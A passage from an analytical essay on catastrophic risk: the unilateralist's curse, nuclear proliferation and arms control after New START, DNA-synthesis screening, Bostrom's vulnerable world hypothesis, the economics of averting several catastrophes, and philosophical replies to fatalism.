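| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 99.99% |
| One of them decides for all | 16% | 84% |
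| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| They hold a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They pool their estimates and use the average | 1% | 99% |

The actors are equally fallible in every row. Changing only how they decide cuts the chance of the harmful act from 58 per cent to 3 per cent or less, which is a good reason to doubt step 4 of the argument, that nothing anyone does can change the risk. But the rules don't prevent accidents, such as the test scenario that appeared on the screens at NORAD.

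Voting also works this well only if the errors are independent. If all five actors relied on the same misleading report and so made the same error, the harmful act would go ahead 16 per cent of the time whether they voted or acted separately. Shared errors weaken the curse, since five actors are then no more likely to cause harm than one, but they also make it useless to ask the other four.

It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest polling those who are able to act, because they are often easy to identify, but they note that this would exclude actors who lack the ability only because they judged the act to be a bad idea and never developed it. A poll of the nine nuclear states, for instance, would leave out every country that considered nuclear weapons and rejected them. The millions of people the act would affect would also have no vote. And an actor might want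 a vote while intending to ignore the result, which seems unfair to those who would respect it.

The curse also applies when any one actor can block something good. If a worthwhile treaty needs nine states to sign it, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 37 per cent chance of failing. Bostrom and colleagues think that some vetoes in the UN Security Council may be mistakes of this kind, although others reflect national interests.

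### Why acting on one's own estimate is not an equilibrium

In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published an analysis of juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict, so a rational juror should consider what those votes would imply about the evidence. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the LessWrong forum, applies the same reasoning to the unilateralist's curse.

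Suppose that three researchers could each publish a risky paper, which is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each has a private impression of it that is right 75 per cent of the time. One of them has a favourable impression and expects the other two to act on theirs. If either of them publishes, her own choice makes no difference. It matters only if both decline, and they will both decline only if both have unfavourable impressions. One favourable impression against two unfavourable ones leaves a 25 per cent chance that the paper is good, so she should decline too. With five researchers, the chance would be less than 4 per cent. In general, for n researchers who are each right with probability a, it is

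1 / (1 + (a/(1 − a))ⁿ⁻²)

With three or more researchers, this is always below a half, so she would do better by declining. Everyone acting on their own impressions is therefore not an equilibrium.

Everyone declining is not an equilibrium either. If the others would stay silent whatever they thought, a researcher learns nothing from their silence. Her own favourable impression then makes the paper 75 per cent likely to be good, so she should publish it. In the equilibrium the post proposes, researchers with unfavourable impressions decline, and those with favourable ones publish only some of the time, at random. With fifteen researchers, each one with a favourable impression publishes about 15 per cent of the time. If the paper is harmful, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is then 43 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if they all acted on their own impressions.

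In this equilibrium, the chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper levels off at about 42 per cent as the number of researchers grows, rather than approaching 100 per cent. That is still much worse than a majority vote among the fifteen, which would approve a harmful paper less than 2 per cent of the time.

The 42 per cent figure also rests on the assumption that publishing a bad paper is no worse than withholding a good one. If the researchers wanted to be 70 per cent sure before publishing, the figure would fall to about 12 per cent, although they would publish only 31 per cent of good papers. If they wanted to be more than 75 per cent sure, they would publish nothing. A mistake that might end everything is far worse than a missed benefit, so well-meaning actors who took this difference into account would hold back unless they had very strong evidence. Their p would be much lower than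 the simple version of the curse implies.

This disagrees with Bostrom and colleagues less than it first appears to. They define the curse for actors who rely on their own judgement, and the thresholds of 0.54 and 1 come from the same reasoning about being the one whose choice matters. The main question is how many people reason this way.

This takes a lot of knowledge. The researcher has to know roughly how many others are considering the paper, how good their judgement is and whether they share her goal. She must expect them to be rational, and they must expect the same of her. Game theorists usually assume that such facts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. If the others have never thought about the paper, their silence is no evidence against it. There is also more than one equilibrium. For example, a single researcher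 could follow her own impression while the rest always decline, which is the rule about the tallest person. If the researchers cannot communicate, they may not know which equilibrium to follow.

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if rational people start with the same prior beliefs, and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) discusses a version for actions. Like-minded actors, who would do the same thing given the same information, must all do the same thing if their actions are common knowledge. This might seem to rule out the problem, because one of ten like-minded laboratories could not publish while the other nine declined if all their decisions were common knowledge.

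However, the theorem does not apply to laboratories that keep their plans secret from one another. It also does not apply to *The Progressive*. The magazine's staff knew that governments were keeping the secret, but they thought this was wrong and were not like-minded in the required sense.

### How people decide in experiments

Lewis and colleagues ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered scenarios, while laypeople played economic games. Everyone who could impose an event on the group had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

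*Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 computer simulation, reproduces the game from the fifth experiment. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member chooses B, in which case everyone gets B. Each member receives a private clue pointing to one of the boxes and the probability, from 51 to 100 per cent, that the clue is right. Members decide in advance how strong a clue for B must be before they will impose B on the group.

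A person playing alone should accept any clue for B. In equilibrium, members of a group of three should require a clue that is about 75 per cent reliable, and members of a group of forty about 96 per cent. Baldava approximates the experimental data with an average threshold of about 76 per cent in groups of three, which is close to ideal, and about 77 per cent in groups of forty, which is much too low. When the prize is in A, simulated groups of forty would wrongly open B about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent if they used the equilibrium threshold. These figures come from a simplified model of the players, so the real error rates may have been quite different, but a threshold that barely rises with group size seems unlikely to protect a large group.

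Lewis and colleagues explain people's choices by two opposing tendencies. People often impose an event when their own information suggests it is only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But they also dislike being solely responsible if things turn out badly, so they sometimes decline to impose an event that looks desirable. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people impose too often. Aversion to responsibility reduces this excess when only a few people can impose the event and they know the stakes are high.

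In the simulation, raising the prize from one cent to a dollar raises the average threshold by 4.4 points. That would make groups of three slightly too cautious but would hardly help groups of forty. If the pattern holds for real dangers, it is more reassuring about the leaders of nine nuclear states than about 180,000 biologists. But the stakes of a nuclear war are far higher than a dollar, and leaders who fear looking weak may feel responsible for holding back as well as for acting.

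Experience may help people avoid the winner's curse. In a 2003 study of federal auctions, Hendricks and colleagues found that firms handled it well. But companies that bid regularly can learn from overpaying, whereas nobody gets a second try after a disaster.

### When the lone dissenter is right

Many people we now admire acted against the wishes of those around them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, mentions Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that in most areas acting alone does far more good than harm. A principle of conformity would add to the strong pressure people already face to conform, from loyalty to their friends to the threat of losing funding or going to prison.

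Some of these examples do not count against the principle, because the curse applies to people who share a goal and disagree about how to achieve it. Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, were defying people with different goals. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about Galileo and the Catholic Church.

In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided that a warning of American missiles was false, and so prevented an action rather than starting one. If several people must each accept a warning before anyone launches, each additional person makes an accidental war less likely. They may stop the process too often, as in the treaty example, but wrongly ignoring a warning is usually a much smaller mistake than starting a nuclear war over a false one. Petrov's case therefore supports requiring several people to agree before acting more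 than it supports letting any one of them act alone.

Semmelweis is a harder case for defenders of the principle. He was a nineteenth-century doctor who wanted his colleagues to disinfect their hands. They cared as much as he did about keeping patients alive, but most of them had learnt the same medicine and shared the same error, so they would have voted against him. Unlike someone whose experiment might cause a disaster, though, he could try his idea in one ward, and the hospital could have stopped if it had done harm.

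The post acknowledges that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, need particular caution, but argues that the dangers there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The staff of *The Progressive* appear to have been altruists of this kind, though one magazine article does not show that such people are a major part of the risk.

Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this objection. They say it is not at all clear that the world would be better if everyone had followed the principle in the past. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the other people with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them and would have voted against it, but a vote that included the wider public might have gone the other way. They also suspect that people remember successful mavericks better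 than failed ones.

In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they find embarrassing. If people are already too deferential, the curse may have been bringing them closer to the right amount of independence, and removing it without also reducing their deference could make things worse. The principle could also help groups that are better left uncoordinated. Members of a criminal cartel would find it easier to stick together if each stopped trusting his own judgement about when to leave.

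The 2013 paper also suggests that the past benefits of independence may have been partly luck. Many separate innovators may in effect have made a single bet that science and invention would turn out well. They won, but that does not prove the bet was wise or that the next one will succeed. A long run of beneficial inventions is especially weak evidence about disasters, because it suffers from the same survivorship bias as the nuclear record.

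Armstrong offers a practical way to decide when caution matters. Drug researchers should usually send a promising molecule on for further testing even if a computer predicts side effects, because later tests are meant to catch them. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people think worthless, since society benefits from the few that work. He thinks the curse matters most where such protections are missing or weak, as with extreme risks, under-regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future artificial intelligence in all three categories. He also mentions research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. When others challenged it, the researchers relied on internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Scientists had developed these reviews for ordinary experiments, not for ones that might start a pandemic.

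## How coordination and restraint could lower the yearly chance

People can lower n or p in at least four ways. They can keep the dangerous capability from some of the actors, make each actor less likely to err, require a second person's agreement, or build defences that make the act less destructive. The table applies each measure to the nine nuclear states, using the same illustrative p of 0.1 per cent a year and assuming that the measure works for the whole century.

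| What changes | Chance of a century without disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Six states have the bomb instead of nine | 55% |
| Every state halves its p | 64% |
| Two people must agree, and a tenth of errors strike both | 91% |
| Defences prevent nine disasters in ten | 91% |
| Two people must agree, and their errors are independent | 99.9% |

These figures depend on an assumed value of p, and nobody knows the true value. But if any of the four works even modestly in practice, step 4 of the argument is false.

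### Fewer states with the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. If 25 states each had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster, the chance of a century without one would be only 8 per cent. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, attributes this smaller number partly to treaties and other efforts to stop the weapons spreading. The main treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which nearly every country without the bomb has promised not to build one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

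The difficulty and expense of producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium also limited the spread of nuclear weapons, since a bomb needs several kilograms of one or the other. It is therefore hard to know how many countries the treaty stopped, and Kennedy may simply have been too pessimistic.

The number of nuclear states has also fallen at times. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and remains the only state to have given up an arsenal it built itself. By the end of 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. No state has given up nuclear weapons since, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has given others little encouragement to do so. Going from nine nuclear states to six would require three more to do what South Africa did. It seems quite likely that those three would be the ones least likely to start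 a war anyway, which would make the gain smaller than in the table.

### Fewer errors by each state

Some precautions against attack make accidents more likely. The United States once kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. According to Bostrom, this was very costly and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium but causing no nuclear explosion. The flights ended that year.

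Missile submarines served the same purpose more safely, because an enemy had little chance of finding and sinking them all at once. By the mid-1960s both superpowers were reasonably sure that they could retaliate after an attack, so they had less reason to fire first in a crisis. This required no treaty, because each side built submarines for its own protection and made the other side safer as a result. The safety may have been partly an illusion, though, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the navy knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

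Governments have also made unauthorised launches harder. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could set one off without a code from higher up. Such locks protect against a rogue officer or a thief, but not against a president who believes a false warning. An American president can still order a launch without anyone's agreement. Launch controls also depend on who is in charge of them. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the coup leaders held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

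The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 happened after these improvements, and scholars disagree about how close any of the near misses came to war. Bostrom mentions a 2013 estimate, based on a set of near misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, among others, think the chance of war was very low throughout. There is good evidence that governments closed particular routes to accidental war, but very little about how far p fell as a result.

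The yearly chance may also rise again. Bostrom warns that advances in remote sensing, drones and artificial intelligence are making it easier to find and destroy an enemy's weapons, especially when the enemy has only a few. A state that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them quickly.

### Requiring two people to agree

Suppose a launch in each of the nine states requires two people's approval, and each person has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of wrongly approving one. If their errors are independent, the chance that both err in the same year is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Over nine states and a hundred years, that adds up to about 0.09 per cent, which gives the 99.9 per cent in the table. This slightly overstates the danger, because two errors in the same year might be months apart and concern different launches.

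Now suppose that a tenth of each person's errors strike both at once, perhaps because they are looking at the same faulty display. If c is the fraction of errors that they share, the chance of a wrong launch in one state is about

cp + ((1 − c)p)²

With c at one tenth, the first term is 0.01 per cent and the second is less than one in a million. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared errors, and the chance of a century without disaster drops to 91 per cent. Adding a third person watching the same display leaves it at 91 per cent, while reducing the shared errors from a tenth to a hundredth raises it to 99 per cent. A separate source of information therefore reduces the risk much more than another officer does. At NORAD, separate information from satellites and radars exposed the false alarm.

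Experts can share an error for years without knowing it. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists calculated that their new hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Requiring a second scientist to approve the test would not have helped if that scientist had made the same assumption. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one showing that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

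In biology, companies that make DNA to order can act as the second person by comparing each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Several formed a consortium for this purpose in 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. The results have been mixed. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA.

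A customer refused by one company can also try another, whereas a single launch officer's refusal may prevent a launch. Suppose each of ten companies has a 90 per cent chance of spotting a dangerous order, and the customer is willing to try them all. If the companies' errors are independent, the chance that at least one would fill the order is 65 per cent. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse, and when customers can shop around, screening is only as good as the least careful supplier. Bostrom would prefer a small number of closely monitored suppliers and would restrict who can buy machines for making DNA.

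Shared errors affect screening too. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that screening software missed many genes for toxins that an artificial intelligence program had redesigned. Software developers produced a patch, which caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. When companies use the same software, a gap in it can let the same order through at many of them until a patch closes it for all.

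US rules on DNA screening have been less stable than the screening software. In 2024 the White House published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Screening in the United States was still largely voluntary at the start of 2026.

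### Defences, and restraint where there are none

A defence that prevents nine disasters in ten has the same effect on h as a 90 per cent cut in everyone's p. It also works against deliberate attackers. Sotos recommends biological defences but gives several reasons why they might fail.

The first difficulty is speed. After an attack, doctors would have to detect the disease and identify the microbe. Someone would then have to develop, test and manufacture a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, and get it to people before the disease took hold. Political leaders would also have to use the defences in time. A different microbe might need a new remedy. The genome of influenza A has about 14,000 letters, and changing any two gives some 880 million variants, although very few would behave differently enough to matter.

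People might have a good reason to refuse protection. Sotos imagines hospitals that treat cancer with highly contagious engineered viruses. Nobody would want a vaccine against those viruses, because it would rule out this treatment later. If a million hospital workers could engineer them, p would have to be below one in a billion to keep the chance of catastrophe over ten years to 1 per cent. Sotos thinks keeping p that low may be impossible, "given human nature".

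There may be no adequate defence against some organisms, possibly including mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might largely fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could spread through the environment and kill people, animals and plants on an enormous scale. The scientists doubted that countermeasures would be adequate. They called on researchers not to create mirror life, and on funders not to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe. Some of the 38 scientists had previously been working towards a mirror cell.

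They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away, and no laboratory has announced one. The number of actors is therefore still zero, and keeping it at zero is much easier than disarming. No army depends on mirror bacteria, and the call still lets chemists make individual mirror-image molecules, some of which are useful as drugs.

It is too early to count this as a success, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in the past two years even without the call. The call has no inspectors or penalties, and it will be properly tested only if the work becomes easy enough for a single laboratory that thinks the danger is exaggerated.

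### After New START

Coordination can also break down, as it has between the United States and Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, ending a series of such agreements that began in 1972. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and allowed each to inspect the other's sites.

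Much of the treaty had stopped working years earlier. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped sharing the data the treaty required. Both governments said they were still observing the limits, but neither could properly check the other's compliance.

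Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump ignored the offer. He called the treaty a bad deal and wanted a new one that would include China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. China refused. Russia replied that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said it was hard to imagine an informal extension. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the United States and Russia were not talking and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals. According to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia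 Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026), Peskov was still calling for negotiations in late September and warned that they would take a long time.

On 19 October Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in November, as the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported in *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). No new treaty has been signed, but on 16 November the US ambassador to NATO said that one with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to the Russian state agency РИА Новости's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026).

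It is hard to say how much the end of New START has raised h. The treaty did not affect the number of nuclear states, and the 1,550 warheads it allowed each side were already more than enough for a disaster. The world's stockpile has fallen by more than 80 per cent since its peak of about 70,000 in 1986, while the number of nuclear states has grown slightly. The treaty probably lowered p mainly by letting each side know what the other had, so that neither had to assume the worst. Most of that benefit was gone by 2023. In the week the treaty expired, the two governments agreed to restore high-level talks between their armed forces, which had been suspended since 2021. Those talks may do more to prevent an accidental war than the limit on warheads did.

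Temporary agreements have only a small effect over a century. Suppose, very generously, that a treaty like New START halved every nuclear state's p for the 15 years it was in force, after which p returned to 0.1 per cent. The chance of a century without disaster would rise from 41 to 43 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if the halving lasted the whole century.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom worries that a future technology could make this kind of failure fatal. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs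 itself. By devastation he means at least 15 per cent of people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Either could fall well short of a disaster in the strict sense.

The present way of governing the world, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, so a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

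To show why ordinary restraint might not be enough, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not keep the ingredients from people. Secrecy would fail because somebody would leak the method or rediscover it. The threat of punishment would not deter people willing to die. One country's caution would not stop attackers elsewhere.

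Even halving the number of people who wanted to use such a weapon might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. In Sotos's formula, halving n halves h, but Bostrom allows for uncertainty about how destructive a new weapon would be. It might let one person kill a million people or everybody, so nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the original number would have been enough and half would not. If the number required is equally likely to be anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one to a thousand, there is about a 10 per cent chance that it lies between the halved number and the original. On a scale from one to a million, the chance is about 5 per cent.

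Bostrom's remedy for such a weapon is policing that stops people before they act. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can send a drone or the police. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He also thinks governments might have to build it in advance, because a dangerous discovery could give them only days or hours of warning.

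Surveillance of citizens is meant to prevent deliberate destruction, and would do little about states that blunder into war. In another of Bostrom's examples, weapons give an overwhelming advantage to whoever strikes first, so two governments that both want peace might attack out of fear of each other. Preventing this would require a global authority strong enough to make both disarm and to inspect them afterwards.

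Neither remedy would help if everyone made the same mistake. In another of his cases, a physics experiment that scientists consider safe destroys the planet. Even perfectly coordinated governments would have approved it, because they would all have believed its benefits outweighed its risks.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and does not say that these powers would be desirable overall. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion. If the wrong people captured a world government, there might be nowhere left to try anything better. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

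The arithmetic partly supports this worry. A world authority that took control of every nuclear weapon would reduce n from nine to one. At the illustrative figures, this would lower h only if the authority's p was below about 0.9 per cent a year. At least for people who think a permanent tyranny would be as bad as a nuclear war, that p would have to include the chance that the authority became one. There is no experience from which to estimate this p.

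Bostrom suggests designing a surveillance system so that it works only with the permission of several independent parties. This applies the two-person rule and has the same weakness, because a terrorist attack might frighten all the parties into agreeing at once. He also argues that a well-meaning system, built carefully in calm times, might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but the people who build the first system cannot choose who will control it later.

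A precaution can be worthwhile even if it does not reduce p to zero, which Sotos doubts is possible without perfect surveillance. At the illustrative figures, cutting every state's p by nine tenths raises the chance of getting through a century from 41 to 91 per cent. Perfect surveillance would add at most another 9 percentage points and might create a new danger.

### Why it may be right not to avert every catastrophe

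Precautions also cost money. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that it can be right not to avert some catastrophes, even if averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless people avert them. Each would halve consumption, and averting each one costs 35 per cent of consumption both now and at that date. Without the catastrophes or the cost of averting them, consumption would be 1 in both periods. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so losing a given amount hurts more when people are poorer.

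| What people do | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would pay up to 40 per cent of consumption to avert either catastrophe if the other were left to happen. Averting each one costs 35 per cent, so both projects look worthwhile when considered separately. But once people have paid for the first, they are poorer and would pay at most 33 per cent for the second, so they do best by averting just one.

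In the fuller model, catastrophes arrive at random and benefits add while costs multiply. Let K be the proportional loss of welfare from paying to avert a catastrophe, and B the proportional loss that people would just accept in order to avert it. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Suppose that one catastrophe has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, and that two others each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. Doing nothing scores 1. Averting only the first scores 1.33, which is more than averting either of the others alone. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only the second and third gives the highest score, 1.41. A government that started with the most valuable single project would therefore be starting with one that the best plan leaves out.

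Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real dangers, using numbers they call speculative. With a moderate aversion to losses, it is best to avert all but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With a stronger aversion, a climate catastrophe is worth averting, but bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes are not. These results would be a poor basis for a budget, but they show how much the answer can depend on a single assumption about preferences.

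None of this supports living for the present. If at least one precaution is worth its cost when considered alone, doing nothing is never the best policy in their model. The problem arises only when the precautions together take a large share of income. A country that disconnects a test computer from a missile-warning system still has enough money to screen DNA orders.

Their catastrophes also reduce consumption and can happen repeatedly, unlike a disaster in the strict sense, and this changes how the benefits combine. Suppose civilisation faces only two threats, which are independent and each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of ending it. Removing one raises the average wait from about 50 years to 100. If the other is removed as well, civilisation never ends. The second precaution may therefore be worth more than the first, although people would still be poorer when they paid for it.

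### How long a reduction lasts

Some reductions in risk are harder to undo than others. South Africa would need years to rebuild its bombs, and other governments would probably notice. New START expired with no agreed replacement. DNA screening becomes less effective whenever a careless new supplier enters the market, even if every existing supplier screens well.

None of the four ways on its own makes the yearly chance, h, keep falling fast enough to give any chance of avoiding disaster forever. With six nuclear states, h would still be constant, and a two-person rule would still not prevent errors that affect both people. People would have to keep finding new ways to reduce h faster than new technologies created new actors.

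The evidence for lasting but limited reductions is much better. For half a century, the number of nuclear states has stayed far below Kennedy's forecast, and the United States has not resumed its round-the-clock bomber flights since 1968. Such measures are far less drastic than creating a world government or making everyone wear a camera. They leave h above zero, so they only lengthen the expected wait before a disaster.

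## Whether a disaster that will come anyway is worth delaying

If a disaster is certain to happen eventually, precautions can only delay it, and some people conclude that taking them is not worth the trouble. Versions of this reasoning are more than two thousand years old.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers called this the idle or lazy argument. Bailly, in *Stoicism*, illustrates it with an illness. You are fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever it is will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one changes nothing. The same argument applies to any effort to achieve anything, which suggests that something is wrong with it. Buller's *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) points out that anyone who believed it could end up doing nothing at all.

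Its targets were the Stoics, who thought that fate determines everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, the Stoic Chrysippus replied that fate can work through what people do. If a patient is going to recover because a doctor treats her, fate has settled both the treatment and the recovery, and it may still be true that she would die without the doctor. Similarly, a man who is going to wrestle tomorrow still needs an opponent.

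Chrysippus accepted that some things will happen whatever anyone does. For example, a mortal being will die at some time. Cicero's example was that Socrates would die on a particular day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this example inapt because the day depended on what Socrates did. Similarly, even if a disaster is bound to happen eventually, people may be able to affect when it happens.

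The argument became popular again in London during the Second World War, when people said that a bomb that was going to kill them had their number on it. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, imagines setting off for an air-raid shelter when the siren sounds. A fatalist objects that if a bomb is going to kill you, precautions won't save you, and if it isn't, you don't need any.

Dummett thinks the mistake involves the word "if". Suppose you are going to survive the raid. Then, in a weak sense of "if", you will survive if you stay in bed, simply because you will survive. But as long as you are in fact going to the shelter, it is also true in that sense that you will die if you stay in bed. The first statement therefore does not show that the shelter is useless.

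Suppose a raid would kill 100 of the 10,000 people in a district if they all stayed in bed, but only 20 if they all went to shelters. Shelters are unnecessary for the 9,900 who would have survived in bed and useless to the 20 who die anyway, but they save the other 80. The fatalist leaves out these 80. Nobody knows beforehand who they are, so everyone has a reason to go to a shelter. Charlow (2022) similarly says in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision* that a reasonable precaution always has a point, which is to reduce risk.

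Some philosophers have tried to avoid fatalism by denying that statements about the future are already true or false. On the usual reading of Aristotle, "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is neither true nor false until the matter is settled. Dummett thinks this does not help, because the fatalist can instead say that the statement either will become true or will become false. The air-raid example shows that the denial is also unnecessary. Even if it is already true that you will survive, you may survive because you went to the shelter.

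### Dominance and disarmament

People can make the same mistake with a table of outcomes. One choice dominates another if it is better whatever else happens. In Charlow's example, someone who enjoys smoking would rather smoke whether or not he is going to get cancer. Smoking therefore seems to be the better choice, even though he would much prefer not smoking and staying healthy to smoking and getting cancer. The table leaves out that smoking makes cancer more likely.

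The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey compared keeping nuclear weapons with disarming in an example in *The Logic of Decision*, which has a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) describes the example. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nuclear weapons | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 10 |

Disarming is better in both columns, because a war without nuclear weapons is less destructive and peace without them is cheaper. But if the weapons deter attacks, the chance of war might be 5 per cent with them and 50 per cent without them. Keeping them would then be worth −5 on average and disarming −20. Disarming would be better only if it kept the chance of war below 25 per cent.

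As Jeffrey points out, dominance settles the matter only if we assume that the chance of war is the same whichever choice the country makes. A supporter of disarmament could defend this assumption by arguing that nuclear weapons prevent some deliberate wars but cause about as many accidental ones. That may be true, but it needs evidence about accidents and deterrence. McMahan (1986) similarly argues that comparing whether it is better to be "red than dead" can form part of an argument about nuclear policy, but the argument must also consider how likely each outcome is.

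A correlation between an act and a disaster does not show that avoiding the act would make the disaster less likely, because some acts are only symptoms of a danger. Jeffrey discusses such cases in a later text, *Decision*. If people buy fallout shelters mainly when war is likely, purchases will rise with the chance of war, but refusing to buy one would not make war less likely.

Step 5 of the argument for living in the present is weak for the same reason. Even if disaster is eventually certain, precautions could be worthwhile because they could make the early dates less likely. Showing this benefit requires a table with a column for each possible date. If the only columns are "disaster" and "no disaster", the second never applies and the first groups a disaster next year with one in ten thousand years, so spending money on precautions looks like a waste.

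### One-off and lasting reductions

If the chance of disaster each year is h, the average wait is about 1/h years, so permanently halving h from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent doubles the wait from 100 years to 200. A government that halves h for one year lengthens the expected wait by only six months, because it lowers the chance of disaster in that year by half a percentage point, and avoiding disaster then gives people another 100 years on average.

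Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a similar model to work out how valuable such reductions are. The model assumes that each century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction. Thorstad takes 20 per cent a century as a pessimistic figure, equivalent to an h of about 0.22 per cent a year. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by then.

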